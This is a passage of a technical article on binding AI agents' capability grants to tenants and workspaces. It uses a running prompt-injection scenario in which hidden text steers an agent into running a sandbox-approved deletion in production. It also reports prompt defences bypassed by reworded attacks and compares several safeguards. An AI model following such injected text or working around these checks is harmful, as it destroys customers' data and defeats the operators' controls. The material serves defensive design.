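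The defences in the prompt worked on some models and failed on others. On vulnerable models, attackers got past the defences either by rewording the attack to avoid suspicious keywords or by adapting to them.

The external monitor gave more consistent results in 1,350 sandbox trials. In 750 of these, it received a forged, altered, reused or unsigned record, and it rejected all of these records before they reached the model. In the other 600, no file outside a token's permitted scope was lost, despite 83 attempts to delete one.

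Of those 83 attempts, 34 used symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. The paths appeared to be inside the permitted folder but led outside it. A monitor that checked only the text of the path would have allowed the deletions.

The monitor did not prevent misuse within the permitted scope. In 31 of 42 trials, a component with a valid token caused deletions that the token covered. Context binding does not prevent this kind of misuse either.

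The paper describes the sandbox trials as a test that the code works as designed, not as a measure of resistance to a determined attacker. In a separate set of 473 attacks, one succeeded because of a programming flaw that has since been fixed. The October version withdraws the August claim that the code and data were public, so other researchers can't rerun the trials.

### Two defects in reading the claims

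An executor can verify a signature correctly and then misread the signed claims. Baig and colleagues found two such defects while developing the hotel service, which reads a user's permitted hotels from group names such as `/tenants/42/manager` in a signed token.

#### Different digits, same tenant

The first defect involved the digits in those names. The service was written in Python and used the pattern `\d` to find the tenant number. In Python, that pattern matches decimal digits from every writing system, including Arabic-Indic and Devanagari. The conversion function `int()` then turns them all into ordinary numbers:

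| Group name | Tenant number after conversion |
|---|---:|
| `/tenants/42/manager` | 42 |
| `/tenants/٤٢/manager` | 42 |
| `/tenants/042/manager` | 42 |

An administrator would see three different names in a list of groups, but the service would treat them as one tenant. Someone allowed to create a group with an unused name could then gain access to an existing customer. The corrected parser accepts only the digits 0 to 9 and refuses leading zeros. The grants in the Acme example avoid the conversion because the executor compares `tn_4b82e1` with its own value character by character.

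#### Skipping what should be refused

The second defect concerned malformed entries in a user's list of permissions. If the service skips a bad entry and accepts the rest, the user loses access to one hotel without explanation. Staff are likely to look for a software fault, and may take a long time to find the bad entry in the token. Baig and colleagues therefore refuse the whole token when an entry appears to grant access but is malformed.

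The one exception is an entry for a folder of groups, which the service now skips and records instead of refusing the token. Such an entry contains no claim to access, and an administrator can easily add one by clicking on the folder when trying to select a group inside it. Refusing the token for this reason had locked a user out of hotels they were entitled to manage.

A capability grant for a single action has no other entries to fall back on, so the executor should refuse it if any required claim is missing or malformed. Skipping is especially dangerous in code like this:

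```
if token.workspace exists and token.workspace != ctx.workspace:
    refuse
```

The first condition lets a grant without a workspace pass in every workspace, so an attacker who can still obtain a grant in the old format can bypass the new check. A developer might write the condition this way to keep older grants working during an upgrade.

### How much time the checks take

Three of the systems have published timings, which cover different work:

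| System | What the researchers timed | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Faramesh | Putting the action in standard form, evaluating policy and recording the decision | 2.24 ms median |
| CONTINUITY | Verifying the full chain of evidence | 4.21 ms median |
| CONTINUITY | Producing and verifying that chain, issuing a permit and carrying out a simulated action | 7.17 ms median |
| aiAuthZ | Added time for each decision | At most 0.03 ms |

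The slowest 5% of Faramesh's decisions took at least 9.61 ms, but that is mainly the issuer's work, since an executor doesn't evaluate the policy again. CONTINUITY's verification time is closer to an executor's task, but it covers signatures from several components, while the Acme worker has one grant and one proof to check. None of these figures shows how long a busy service would take to check a revocation list or a record of used grants over a network, which could easily exceed the time spent on cryptography.

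Comparing two more short strings adds almost no time, but restricting the database query can add much more. Baig and colleagues measured a 57-fold difference in query time when a filter that tested each row against a user's whole list of hotels stopped the database from using its index. Another form of the query restored the speed where the tenant column had an index. A grant for one tenant should avoid the problem, because the worker can search for a single value.

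### A test with two tenants and two workspaces

The smallest useful test has two tenants with two workspaces each. The tester obtains a valid grant in each of the four places and presents it in all four, which gives 16 combinations:

| Grant issued for | Acme sandbox | Acme production | Borealis sandbox | Borealis production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme sandbox | **Pass** | Refuse: workspace | Refuse: tenant | Refuse: tenant |
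| Acme production | Refuse: workspace | **Pass** | Refuse: tenant | Refuse: tenant |
| Borealis sandbox | Refuse: tenant | Refuse: tenant | **Pass** | Refuse: workspace |
| Borealis production | Refuse: tenant | Refuse: tenant | Refuse: workspace | **Pass** |

Only the four matching pairs should pass. They matter as much as the refusals, because an executor that rejects everything would get the other 12 right.

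Every attempt should use the same call, arguments, issuer key and audience, and the arguments should refer to data that exists in all four databases. Each attempt also needs a new grant. Otherwise the executor may refuse a grant because an earlier attempt used it, and the workspace check will appear to work. For the same reason, the tester should read the logged cause of each refusal, and confirm that no database changed and that the refused grant still works in the tenant and workspace it was issued for.

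An executor that doesn't compare workspaces will wrongly accept the four combinations that cross between one tenant's sandbox and production. A missing tenant comparison is harder to detect if every workspace has a globally unique identifier, because the workspace check will still refuse all the combinations that cross between tenants, and only the logged reasons will be wrong. The tester can expose this with a specially signed grant that combines Borealis's tenant identifier with the identifier of Acme's production workspace. Acme's production executor should refuse this grant because the tenant doesn't match.

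For a shared executor, the tester should also run the matching pairs in different orders and at the same time, then check which database each job changed. If an Acme job leaves a connection open, the problem may not appear until the next job belongs to Borealis.

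## Would other token safeguards close the gap on their own?

An operator that already uses well-established token safeguards may doubt that its grants also need tenant and workspace claims. To see what each safeguard contributes, suppose Acme's service adds them one at a time to the original grant, which names only the action and its arguments, and which an issuer signs with one key for all customers. Four cases test the result:

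- A thief copies Acme's sandbox grant from a log and uses it in Acme's sandbox.
- Acme's own agent presents its sandbox grant in production.
- Borealis gets a grant under its own permissive policy and presents it to Acme's production executor.
- Acme's agent runs an approved action twice because the first confirmation never arrived.

### Audience restriction

In *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig define a parameter with which a client tells the issuer where it plans to use a token, so that the issuer can restrict the audience to that address. Whether this stops the attack on Acme depends on how finely the service divides its addresses:

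| Audience in the grant | Acme's sandbox grant in Acme production | Borealis's grant in Acme production |
|---|---|---|
| `https://crm.example/mcp` | Accepted | Accepted |
| One address per tenant, such as `https://crm.example/acme/mcp` | Accepted | Refused |
| One address per workspace, such as `https://crm.example/acme/production/mcp` | Refused | Refused |

Campbell and colleagues recommend the middle row for services with several tenants, because a token issued for one tenant's address then fails at another's. They don't discuss workspaces, but a longer path in the address separates those in the same way.

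The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has adopted this mechanism. The July revision of its *Authorization* (2026) says that a client must name the server it wants to reach, and the server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. The server's address may include a path, so an operator can give every workspace its own MCP address, but a service with one address for all its customers also complies.

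The separation can also fail after the operator has set up distinct addresses. Campbell and colleagues allow the issuer to replace the address a client requested with a more general one, so a request for Acme's sandbox could produce a token for the whole host. McGuinness and Hanson's March 2026 Internet-Draft, *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, proposes returning the final address so the client can notice the difference. This helps an honest client, but in the Acme attack, hidden text has misdirected the client itself.

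A client can also ask for one token with several audiences, which carries every requested permission to every address. If Acme's agent requests `read` and `delete` for both its sandbox and production, it gets permission to delete in production even if it needed to delete only in the sandbox. Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to name a single address.

A correct audience on an MCP token covers only part of the path to the database. The MCP server checks the token when the agent calls it, and may then queue a job for a worker behind another API. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing the agent's token to that API. The worker therefore needs other evidence of authorization, and the grant sent with the job must have its own audience.

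Giving each workspace a separate audience amounts to context binding. Its practical advantage over a `workspace` claim is that the JWT standard requires a recipient to reject a token whose audience claim doesn't include it, while software that doesn't recognize a `workspace` claim will ignore the claim. However, the IETF's DPoP standard reports that many deployments have found audience restriction "prohibitively cumbersome". It should be easier for a service like Acme's host, which runs both the issuer and the executors and can choose the addresses.

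An audience restriction, however narrow, cannot stop someone from using a stolen sandbox grant in the sandbox, or an agent from running an action twice in the intended workspace.

### Proof of possession

DPoP stops a thief who has the grant but not the agent's private key. For each request, the agent signs a proof that covers the HTTP method, the URL without its query string, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.

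DPoP doesn't stop Acme's own agent when hidden text sends it to the production queue, because the agent signs a valid proof for the production address. The address in the proof records where the agent is sending its request, not where the issuer approved the action. If the service reads the workspace from the query string, as in `/jobs?workspace=production`, or from the request body, a standard proof doesn't cover the workspace.

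An IETF standard describes a similar problem in web browsers. Malicious code running in a page may be unable to copy the page's private key but can still use it to sign requests. The standard puts this threat out of scope because there is "most likely no feasible defense" at that layer apart from keeping the malicious code out. An attacker who injects an instruction into Acme's agent gains much the same power over it, without access to the key.

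*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) specifies a token that contains a hash of the client's certificate, which the server compares with the certificate the client used to connect. This stops a thief who has the token but not the certificate's private key, but it doesn't stop an agent from using its own token in the wrong tenant or workspace. The check is harder to apply with a job queue, because the worker connects to the queue and never receives the agent's certificate. The service would have to check the certificate when the agent submits the job, or have the agent sign the job as well.

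If Acme's sandbox and production agents had different keys, the production agent could no longer use the sandbox agent's grant. But if the sandbox agent can reach the production queue, it can still present its own grant there with the matching key, and the proof will pass. To refuse that grant, the production executor would need a list of the keys that belong to production. Borealis's agent also holds the key named in its own grant, so the proof doesn't stop it from using that grant in another tenant.

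### Short expiry

The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived tokens to limit the damage from leaks. Short lifetimes also leave less time to move a grant to another tenant or workspace, but an agent can still submit a job to the wrong queue before the token expires.

In the Acme attack, the production worker took the job two minutes after the issuer signed the grant. A one-minute limit on the grant's lifetime would have stopped that attack, but not one where a worker was free after 30 seconds. The service also can't shorten the limit indefinitely. If legitimate sandbox jobs sometimes wait five minutes, their grants must last at least that long, and the attack works whenever a production worker takes the job before the grant expires.

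Signing the grant only when a worker is ready would allow a lifetime of a few seconds. If the issuer also verifies which worker is requesting the grant, it can apply the policy for that worker's workspace. The attack then fails because the issuer has identified where the action will run. An issuer that signed at the last moment without identifying the workspace would still approve the production deletion under sandbox rules.

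### Single use and durable records

A single-use rule doesn't stop Acme's smuggled grant, because that grant has never been used. If the sandbox and production keep separate lists of used identifiers, the same grant can work once in each.

Some implementations lose their record of used tokens when they restart. codefly, a software library that issues and checks permissions for agents' tool calls, keeps this record only in the memory of each tool process. According to its documentation, this is acceptable because the tokens expire within seconds. With a ten-minute grant like Acme's, a restart would allow a second use until the grant expired.

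#### Repeated requests after an uncertain result

A single-use rule also misses many cases of double execution, because an agent that tries again usually asks for a new token. To measure how often this happens, Xu and colleagues gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and left the result of each uncertain in one of four ways. They ran every combination three times, which produced 10,152 trajectories, or records of an agent's successive steps.

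| What made the result uncertain | Trajectories in which the agent requested an equivalent action |
|---|---:|
| The confirmation got lost | 58.0% |
| The call timed out | 46.0% |
| The response was ambiguous | 31.0% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24.0% |
| All four together | 39.8% |

The overall rate ranged from 36% to 44% across the three model families, so the behaviour wasn't specific to one. Trying again after a timeout is sensible if the first attempt failed, so it isn't always a mistake. The percentages apply only to cases where a result is uncertain, and don't measure how common those cases are in real work.

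The agents repeated a request 4,036 times. An issuer that tracked only token identifiers rejected every attempt to reuse an old token, but signed a new token for each repeated request. SUDP, a published design whose single-use grants cover one exact operation, had the same weakness. Tenant and workspace claims wouldn't have helped, because each new grant would have named the right tenant and workspace.

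Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, prevented all 4,036 duplicates by keeping a lasting record of the user's approval. When the agent asks again, the issuer finds the existing record and doesn't create another. The executor marks the approval as in use before it calls the tool, and after a crash it retries with the same idempotency key. The researchers also killed and restarted processes in 12,000 tests and found no duplicate actions. That result depends on the tool recognising the key. In a control test with a service that didn't, an action could take effect twice.

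The durable record alone doesn't keep an approval in its workspace. CapLease allows a change of executor to update the existing record without the user confirming again. If an operator let such an update replace a sandbox executor with a production one, the approval would cross the workspace boundary and still count as a single use.

#### Reserving part of a budget

Some approvals are meant to cover several actions. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, an Internet-Draft, describes a signed capability with a spending limit, and a shared store that keeps the balance. Suppose an agent may spend $2,500 on supplies and wants to place an order for $400:

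1. The store confirms that the capability is registered and valid and that enough money remains, then reserves $400.
2. Just before the executor contacts the supplier, the store checks again for revocation and counts the $400 as spent.
3. The executor reports whether the order went through. If it can't tell, the $400 stays spent, and someone must investigate the original order.

The store returns the money only if there is proof that the executor never contacted the supplier. This can waste part of the budget on an order that didn't happen, but a lost confirmation can't free the same $400 for another purchase.

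The limit applies to total spending, so it doesn't necessarily prevent a duplicate order. If the agent requests the same supplies under a new operation identifier, the store allows the request as long as money remains. Schrock tells operators to add a separate check when an action must happen only once.

Every executor that can use the capability must share one store, since two independent stores could each allow the full $2,500. If Acme's sandbox and production have separate stores, the production executor refuses a capability registered in the sandbox because the production store has no record of it. If they share a store, refusal depends on whether the capability's permitted actions specify the workspace.

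Schrock also offers a holder proof that covers the intended audience and the identity of the store. This proof stops a thief from using a stolen grant, but Acme's agent could sign a new proof for production. Every implementation must support a simpler method that uses a secret, which works for anyone who learns it.

### Separate keys, queues and cloud accounts

Signing Acme's production grants with a separate key would close the gap without any new claim, provided that Acme's production executor trusts no other key. The executor would then reject both Borealis's grant and the sandbox grant.

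Separate signing keys would close the gap only if each tenant had a different key for each workspace. One key for all sandboxes and another for all production systems would stop Acme's agent from using its sandbox grant in production, but Borealis's production grants would still work in Acme production. A service with 500 tenants and two workspaces per tenant would need 1,000 keys, and replacing each key every 90 days would mean about 11 replacements a day. Software can do this, but each replacement risks giving an executor the wrong key or leaving an old one in place.

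Changing the signing method can remove the separation between sandbox and production, as it can in Codefly. In Codefly's first token format, the host generates a new secret each time it starts a tool process, so a token for one process fails in another. In its second format, a gateway signs tokens with a private key and the tool processes check them with the public key. This avoids distributing secrets, but if one gateway serves both the sandbox and production, a sandbox token's signature is also valid in production.

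The library's tenant and environment fields can close the gap. An operator can make them mandatory, and the verifier then rejects a token that omits either one. The host sets the expected values when it starts the tool process, so the caller can't override them. But if a developer leaves an expected value empty, the verifier skips the comparison for that field.

Trusting too many keys is the main danger. Codefly's verifier can hold several public keys and accept a token that matches any of them, so that it keeps working while an operator replaces a key. Someone trying to end an outage might add the sandbox key to the production verifier. The verifier would then accept sandbox grants too, but nothing would appear wrong because valid production grants would still pass. Storm-0558 exploited a similar weakness in Microsoft's enterprise mail service.

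An executor that serves many tenants must hold many keys. It has to record which tenant and workspace each key covers and compare them with those of the current job. Explicit claims would require the same comparison, but the service would have fewer keys to manage.

Moving the sandbox database to a separate cloud account would not close the gap, because the production worker uses its own access to the live database.

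Separate queues help if the agent can't write to the production queue during sandbox work. Since Acme's agent works in both sandbox and production, trusted software would have to give it a different credential for each session. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision of MCP reinforces a related rule that a client's credentials belong only to the authorisation server that issued them. If each workspace has its own authorisation server, a client that follows this rule won't send its sandbox credentials to production's. The production service still has to refuse a client that breaks the rule.

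### Signed grants or a server ledger

An issuer can also keep the tenant and workspace out of the grant altogether. It gives the agent an opaque reference, a random string such as `gr_8fK2vQ`, and stores the details in a ledger:

| Reference | Tenant | Workspace | Action | Expires | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gr_8fK2vQ` | `tn_4b82e1` | `ws_91c0d7` | `crm.delete_inactive` | 10:10 | No |

When a production worker receives the reference, it sends the reference to the ledger over an authenticated connection. The ledger rejects the request because it comes from `ws_2e60fa` and the approval is for `ws_91c0d7`. The ledger row also needs the argument digest, for the same reason a signed grant does. If the ledger checks only that the reference exists and is unused, the smuggled approval passes, just as it would with an incomplete token.

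Xu and colleagues compared CapLease, which sends the executor a signed description of the approval, with a version that sends a reference and keeps the details on the server. Both versions used the same records and rules, and neither allowed a duplicate in any test. The researchers conclude that the stored state prevents repeated use, not the signed description. By the same reasoning, tenant and workspace identifiers can be kept in the signed description or on the server, provided that software compares them before the action runs.

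The choice between a ledger and signed grants depends on how the service operates. A ledger lets the service revoke an approval immediately, and a leaked reference reveals nothing about the customer or the action, but no job can run while the ledger is unavailable. An executor can verify a signed grant without contacting the issuer, which suits workers in another network or company, and the grant is useful evidence in an investigation.

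That independence matters less for high-risk actions, because the executor must contact a shared store anyway to enforce single use and revocation. The delay can be small. In the CapLease prototype, issuing an approval, marking it as in use and recording completion took 0.92 milliseconds on average, though a ledger in a distant data centre would add network time. OAuth has a standard lookup of this kind, called token introspection, and the mutual TLS standard uses it to return the hash of a client's certificate.

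### When the claims are redundant

Suppose a software company installs a separate copy of its service for every workspace of every customer. Each copy has its own issuer, signing key, queue, executor and database. Acme's production issuer has only the production policy, and the production executor accepts only signatures made with that issuer's key. A valid signature then proves that the production issuer approved the call under the production policy.

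A `workspace` claim would give this executor no new information, because every grant it could accept would contain the same value. If someone mistyped the workspace identifier in the executor's settings, the executor would reject every legitimate job. The extra fields would also have to stay consistent through every upgrade, yet they would not improve security while the keys remain separate. An operator of such a system could reasonably leave the fields out.

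The argument needs all of the following to be true:

- Each issuer signs for one workspace and applies only that workspace's policy.
- No two workspaces share a signing key, including a workspace and its copy.
- Each executor serves one workspace and trusts only that workspace's key, or its replacement during a key change.

A bank that runs two installations on its own machines might satisfy these conditions for years, but a hosting service with shared workers doesn't satisfy the last one. Many services share workers to save money.

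The conditions can also lapse by accident. Engineers who copy a production system to create a test environment may also copy its signing key. The test issuer, with its looser policy, can then sign grants that production accepts. Tenant and workspace claims would catch this mistake only if the copy received a new workspace identifier. The claims are therefore a worthwhile second barrier when the system that creates workspaces assigns the identifiers and the keys come from a different source.

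### The safeguards compared

In the table, each safeguard is the only addition to Acme's original grant, and none handles all four cases. Stopping thieves requires proof of possession, stopping repeated actions requires a durable record, and keeping an approval in its own workspace requires some form of context binding.

| Safeguard | Thief uses the grant in its own workspace | Acme's agent moves a sandbox grant to production | Borealis's grant reaches Acme | Approved action runs twice |
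|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audience for the whole service | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| One audience per workspace | Allowed | **Stopped** | **Stopped** | Allowed |
| DPoP or mutual TLS | **Stopped** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Short expiry | Less time | Less time | Less time | Allowed with a new grant |
| Single-use identifier | Allowed if the thief is first | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with a new grant |
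| Durable record of each approval | Allowed if the thief is first | Allowed unless the record fixes the executor or workspace | Allowed unless the record fixes the executor or tenant | **Stopped** if the tool recognises retries |
| One key per workspace, with executors that trust only their own | Allowed | **Stopped** | **Stopped** | Allowed |
| Ledger that compares tenant and workspace and limits each approval to one execution | Allowed if the thief is first | **Stopped** | **Stopped** | **Stopped** if the tool recognises retries |
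| Signed tenant and workspace claims that the executor compares | Allowed | **Stopped** | **Stopped** | Allowed |

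## How do bound grants handle delegation, promotion to production and changes of tenant?

So far, the agent that obtains a grant has also used it, but larger systems often divide a job. For example, Acme's main agent might plan a clean-up and leave the deletion to a helper. If the main agent hands over its own grant and key, the helper can do everything that grant permits. Attenuation is safer because it lets the main agent create a child grant that may narrow the parent's authority but never widen it.

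### Delegation within a workspace

In Suresh and Gao's AgentCap, a child grant must keep its parent's action and resource. The child can't have a larger budget (the number of calls it permits) or expire later than its parent. Its remaining depth (the number of further delegations it allows) must be smaller than its parent's, so every chain eventually ends.

Context binding needs one more rule, which AgentCap lacks. The child's tenant and workspace must equal the parent's or, if the parent lists several, come from that list. In this invented chain, Acme's main agent delegates to a clean-up agent, which then delegates to a batch agent:

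| Field | Rule for a child | Main agent | Clean-up agent | Batch agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Same | `crm.delete_inactive` | `crm.delete_inactive` | `crm.delete_inactive` |
| Resource | Same | `contacts` | `contacts` | `contacts` |
| Budget | No larger | 3 calls | 1 call | 1 call |
| Expiry | No later | 10:10 | 10:08 | 10:06 |
| Remaining depth | Smaller | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tenant | Same or narrower | `tn_4b82e1` | `tn_4b82e1` | `tn_4b82e1` |
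| Workspace | Same or narrower | `ws_91c0d7` | `ws_91c0d7` | `ws_2e60fa` |
| Result | | Signed by the issuer | **Valid** | **Invalid** |

The batch agent's grant obeys all of AgentCap's rules, yet it would carry a sandbox approval into production. Only the workspace rule rejects it. (AgentCap's same-resource rule would also catch the change if Acme put the workspace in the resource name.)

Under the added rule, a child grant is valid only if it permits at least one pair of tenant and workspace, and no pair that its parent does not permit. If every delegation follows this rule, the last grant can permit only pairs that the issuer originally approved. A child that omits its tenant or workspace must fail validation, since otherwise an agent could widen its authority by deleting a claim.

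AgentCap's gateway checks a chain of grants from the last back to the first. At each step, it verifies the grant's signature, compares the grant with its parent's limits and checks that nobody has revoked it. It then verifies the policy engine's signature on the original grant. The check took a median of 0.15 milliseconds for a three-level chain. In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to escalate delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

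The budget rule compares each child only with its own parent. A main agent allowed three calls could create three children allowed three calls each, for a total of nine, unless the gateway also counts the children's calls against the parent. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately administered agents to future work. Many exchanges between tenants would involve such delegation.

### Creating a child grant offline

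An agent can create a child grant without contacting the issuer. Niyikiza's June 2026 Internet-Draft gives a procedure, which Acme's main agent would follow like this:

1. It chooses tools and argument limits that are no broader than those in its own token.
2. It sets an expiry time no later than its own and increases the delegation depth by one.
3. It adds the helper's public key and a hash of the parent token.
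4. It signs the child with its own private key.

The executor receives the whole chain. It verifies the first token with the issuer's public key and each later token with the key named in its parent. For each call, the helper's proof of possession covers the tool and its arguments.

Unlike AgentCap, this format lets a child narrow the permitted arguments. For example, if the parent allows a cut-off date of 1 January 2023 or 1 January 2024, the child can drop the 2024 date. The child must keep the same argument names, because the executor rejects any call that adds an unlisted argument or omits a listed one.

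It can be hard to prove that one limit is narrower than another. Niyikiza's March version allowed limits written as logical expressions, and it describes this attack on a parent limit of `amount < 10000`:

`(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000`

The expression permits any amount below a million, even though it starts with the parent's limit and appears only to add a condition. The March version used strict bracket rules to prevent this. The June version removes such expressions from its core format and keeps simpler limits, such as exact values, lists and numerical ranges.

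#### Keeping the workspace in the chain

A separate `workspace` claim would not be safe in this format without extra rules, because the standard chain check ignores it. A helper could receive a child token with a different workspace, or none, and the chain would still pass. The March version says a deployment might include tenant context for logging or routing, and warns that any deployment that needs to preserve such information must add its own checks.

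One solution is to make the workspace part of the tool's name:

`https://crm.example/tn_4b82e1/ws_91c0d7/delete_inactive`

The executor compares tool names exactly, and a child token can't add a tool that its parent lacks, so a sandbox token can't produce a child token for the production tool. The production executor must still accept only the tool name that matches its own tenant and workspace.

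The hash of the parent in each child token blocks another route into production. Suppose the main agent uses one key to hold two parent tokens, one for the sandbox and one for production, and each child inherits its parent's workspace. An attacker could take a child of the sandbox parent and attach it to the production parent. The signature would still be valid because both parents use the same key, but the executor would reject the new chain because the child contains the sandbox parent's hash.

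Niyikiza also recommends putting an audience in the helper's proof when several tenants could accept the same chain. As with DPoP, this stops a thief, but a misdirected helper can still sign a proof for production.

Neil (2026), replying on the OAuth mailing list, raised a different problem. A parent token stays valid after an agent derives a child token from it, so a helper might send the parent token back to the agent above. The helper can't use the parent token because it lacks the matching key, but the agent above has that key and might mistake the returned token for a new request. Agents therefore need to check who sent a request as well as whether its token is valid.

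A valid delegation chain can still contain a bad decision. If the parent grant allows two cut-off dates, hidden text might lead the main agent to choose the one that deletes more contacts. Attenuation limits the damage to what the parent grant permits.

#### Asking a server at each step

Under OAuth's existing token exchange standard, an agent instead asks a server for each narrower token. IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a July Internet-Draft, builds on that standard and adds real-time revocation. Revoking a token also cancels the tokens derived from it. The server could check at each exchange whether the tenant is still active, but agents couldn't delegate while the server was unavailable.

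Neither approach is settled. Niyikiza's draft is an individual submission that expires on 17 December 2026. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a September Internet-Draft, uses a similar offline method and is meant to converge with Niyikiza's and Coetzee's formats.

### Promotion to production

Attenuation can't turn a sandbox grant into a production grant, because the parent grant never included production. Developers still need to promote work they have tested in a sandbox to production. They may carry over the code, the arguments and the test result, but not the approval. The production issuer has to evaluate the action again under its own policy and sign a new grant.

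For the Acme deletion, promotion could work as follows:

1. At 10:00 the issuer approves the call under the sandbox policy. A sandbox worker deletes 31 of the 200 synthetic contacts and signs a record of the result, including the argument digest and the workspace.
2. That afternoon, an employee opens the production workspace and asks the agent to run the same clean-up. The application, not the model, identifies the workspace as `ws_2e60fa`.
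3. The production issuer verifies the signature on the test result and confirms that its digest matches the new request. It then applies the production policy, which requires a person's approval.
4. The manager sees that the call deleted 31 of 200 contacts in the sandbox, or about 16%, and would delete 6,100 of 18,400 in production, or about 33%.
5. If the manager approves, the issuer signs a production grant, and a production worker runs the deletion.

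The production issuer may be the same service as the sandbox issuer, provided it applies the production policy to the request. The two grants would differ in these claims:

| Claim | Sandbox grant | Production grant |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | `ws_91c0d7` | `ws_2e60fa` |
| Action and argument digest | `crm.delete_inactive`, `5c1e...a9` | The same |
| Policy version | `v12` | `v31` |
| Valid | 10:00 to 10:10 | 14:20 to 14:30 |
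| Identifier | `g-7f31` | `g-a9c4` |

The difference between 16% and 33% may lead the manager to choose an earlier cut-off date. That would change the digest, so the sandbox result would no longer apply to the proposed call and the agent should repeat the sandbox test.

The test shows that the call ran successfully on invented data, but it can't show that Acme no longer needs 6,100 real customers' records. The issuer also shouldn't accept the agent's statement that a test passed, because hidden text could have caused the agent to make it. The sandbox worker's signature solves that problem, but it certifies only the test result.

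Acme could automate some promotions. For example, its production policy might permit deleting fewer than 50 contacts after a successful test, without a manager's approval. This would still be a production decision, because the issuer would count the production contacts and apply a limit that Acme chose for real data. If the production policy instead approved every tested action, the sandbox policy would effectively govern production.

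The travel-booking example by Subramanian and Sengupta has a similar step. A coordinating agent gives its helpers tokens to find and hold flights and hotels, but not to pay for them. Once the user approves the complete plan, the coordinator revokes those tokens and issues new ones that permit specific payments. The coordinator issues the new tokens itself, whereas Acme's agent must go back to the issuer because production has a different policy.

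### Agents that work for several tenants

Some people and agents need access to many tenants. Suppose an invented marketing agency, Cedar, manages contacts for 40 of the hosting service's customers and runs the same clean-up for each. The issuer could sign 40 grants or put all 40 tenants in one:

| Event | One grant per tenant | One grant for 40 tenants |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker misuses a grant | One tenant's contacts are at risk | All 40 tenants' contacts are at risk |
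| A job reaches the wrong Cedar client | The executor refuses it | The executor accepts it |
| One customer leaves Cedar | The service revokes one grant | The service revokes the grant and signs another for 39 tenants |
| Someone reads a leaked grant | It identifies one customer | It identifies Cedar's whole client list |

Separate grants are therefore the better default. At AgentCap's median of 66.9 microseconds per grant, signing 40 grants would take less than three milliseconds, although looking up each tenant's policy could take longer. Forty approval screens would be a burden, and people would probably stop reading them. The service could instead show one screen listing every tenant and the number of contacts affected, then sign a separate grant for each tenant whose policy allows the action.

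The agent should receive each grant only when it starts work on that grant's tenant. If it holds all 40 at once, an attacker who takes control of the agent can use them all, and the separate grants protect only against routing mistakes and leaks of a single grant.

A grant that lists several tenants is useful as a parent. Cedar's main agent could hold it and derive a child for each tenant, instead of contacting the issuer 40 times. The executor should then accept only grants that name one tenant and one workspace, so that nobody can use the parent directly. Niyikiza's March version had a separate type of token that could create children but not call tools. The June version drops the distinction, so deployers would have to add the rule themselves. The parent also travels with each child, so every executor that checks the chain can see Cedar's full client list.

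The grant should list tenants and workspaces as pairs, not in two separate lists. Suppose the issuer approves Acme's `sandbox` and Borealis's `prod`. With separate lists, one would contain `acme` and `borealis`, and the other `sandbox` and `prod`. An executor that checked each list separately would also accept Acme's `prod`, which nobody approved. Globally unique workspace identifiers also prevent this, but pairs make the intended combinations clear.

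If a list contains both a sandbox and production, an agent could promote its own work just by deriving a production child from the parent grant. The issuer should therefore sign such a list only after evaluating the action under every policy involved.

The hosting service's own administrators may have access to every tenant. It is safer for an administrator to select one tenant in the application, and for the issuer to sign grants for that tenant alone, because a grant for "all tenants" would also cover tenants that joined after it was signed.

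Some actions involve two tenants. Copying contacts from Acme to Borealis, for example, needs one grant to read from Acme and another to write to Borealis, so that each company's policy applies to its own data.

### When a tenant or workspace changes

A signed claim records what was true when the issuer signed it. A workspace may later change owner, merge with another or close, so tenant claims can become outdated. How serious this is depends on the change.

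If the hosting service suspends Acme at 10:03 because of a suspected break-in, a grant issued at 10:00 still names the correct tenant and workspace. Both comparisons pass at 10:05, and the executor runs the job. Context binding can't detect a suspension, so the executor needs another source for the tenant's current status.

Suppose Acme sells part of its business, and production workspace `ws_2e60fa` passes to Borealis. If the service updates the executor's settings to name Borealis as the tenant, the executor will refuse Acme's old grants. If the settings aren't updated, those grants will still work on data that now belongs to Borealis. The outdated setting is more dangerous than the old grants, because they expire within ten minutes, while the setting could stay wrong for months and cause the executor to accept new Acme grants too.

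Merging workspaces can change what an approved call does. If a manager approves the deletion of 6,100 contacts and Acme then combines two production workspaces, the call could also delete contacts the manager didn't consider. The merged workspace should get a new identifier so that old grants fail. Redirecting the old identifier to the merged workspace would avoid interrupting jobs, but it would let earlier approvals apply to the additional contacts.

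The service could handle all these changes through the policy version, which the executor already compares. It would raise the version whenever it suspends, transfers or merges a workspace, and every older grant would fail once the executor received the new version.

#### Expiry, revocation lists and fresh lookups

Niyikiza's draft relies on short token lifetimes because it leaves revoking individual tokens to other specifications. It suggests a maximum of 90 days but recommends much shorter lifetimes in practice. The March version advises that a token for calling a tool should last about as long as one call. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest five-minute tokens that agents must renew. If the service suspends Acme, Acme's agents can't renew their tokens, and no child token can outlast its parent.

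A revocation list cancels grants before they expire. Subramanian and Sengupta recommend that the software holding an agent's credentials check each one before use against the Bitstring Status List, a web standard for publishing the status of many credentials together. An executor could similarly download a revocation list every minute. If the list also included suspended tenants, one entry would cancel every grant issued for Acme. If the executor checks every grant in a chain, as AgentCap does, cancelling the main agent's grant also stops its helpers.

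With a fresh lookup, the executor asks a central service about the grant, tenant and workspace just before acting. Subramanian and Sengupta think the extra delay is usually acceptable because the lookup allows quick revocation. They also describe a version that checks each parent in turn, which takes longer as the chain grows.

The methods behave differently when a service fails. The times below assume ten-minute grants and a list that executors download every minute:

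| Method | How long a grant can work after suspension | If the service is down |
|---|---|---|
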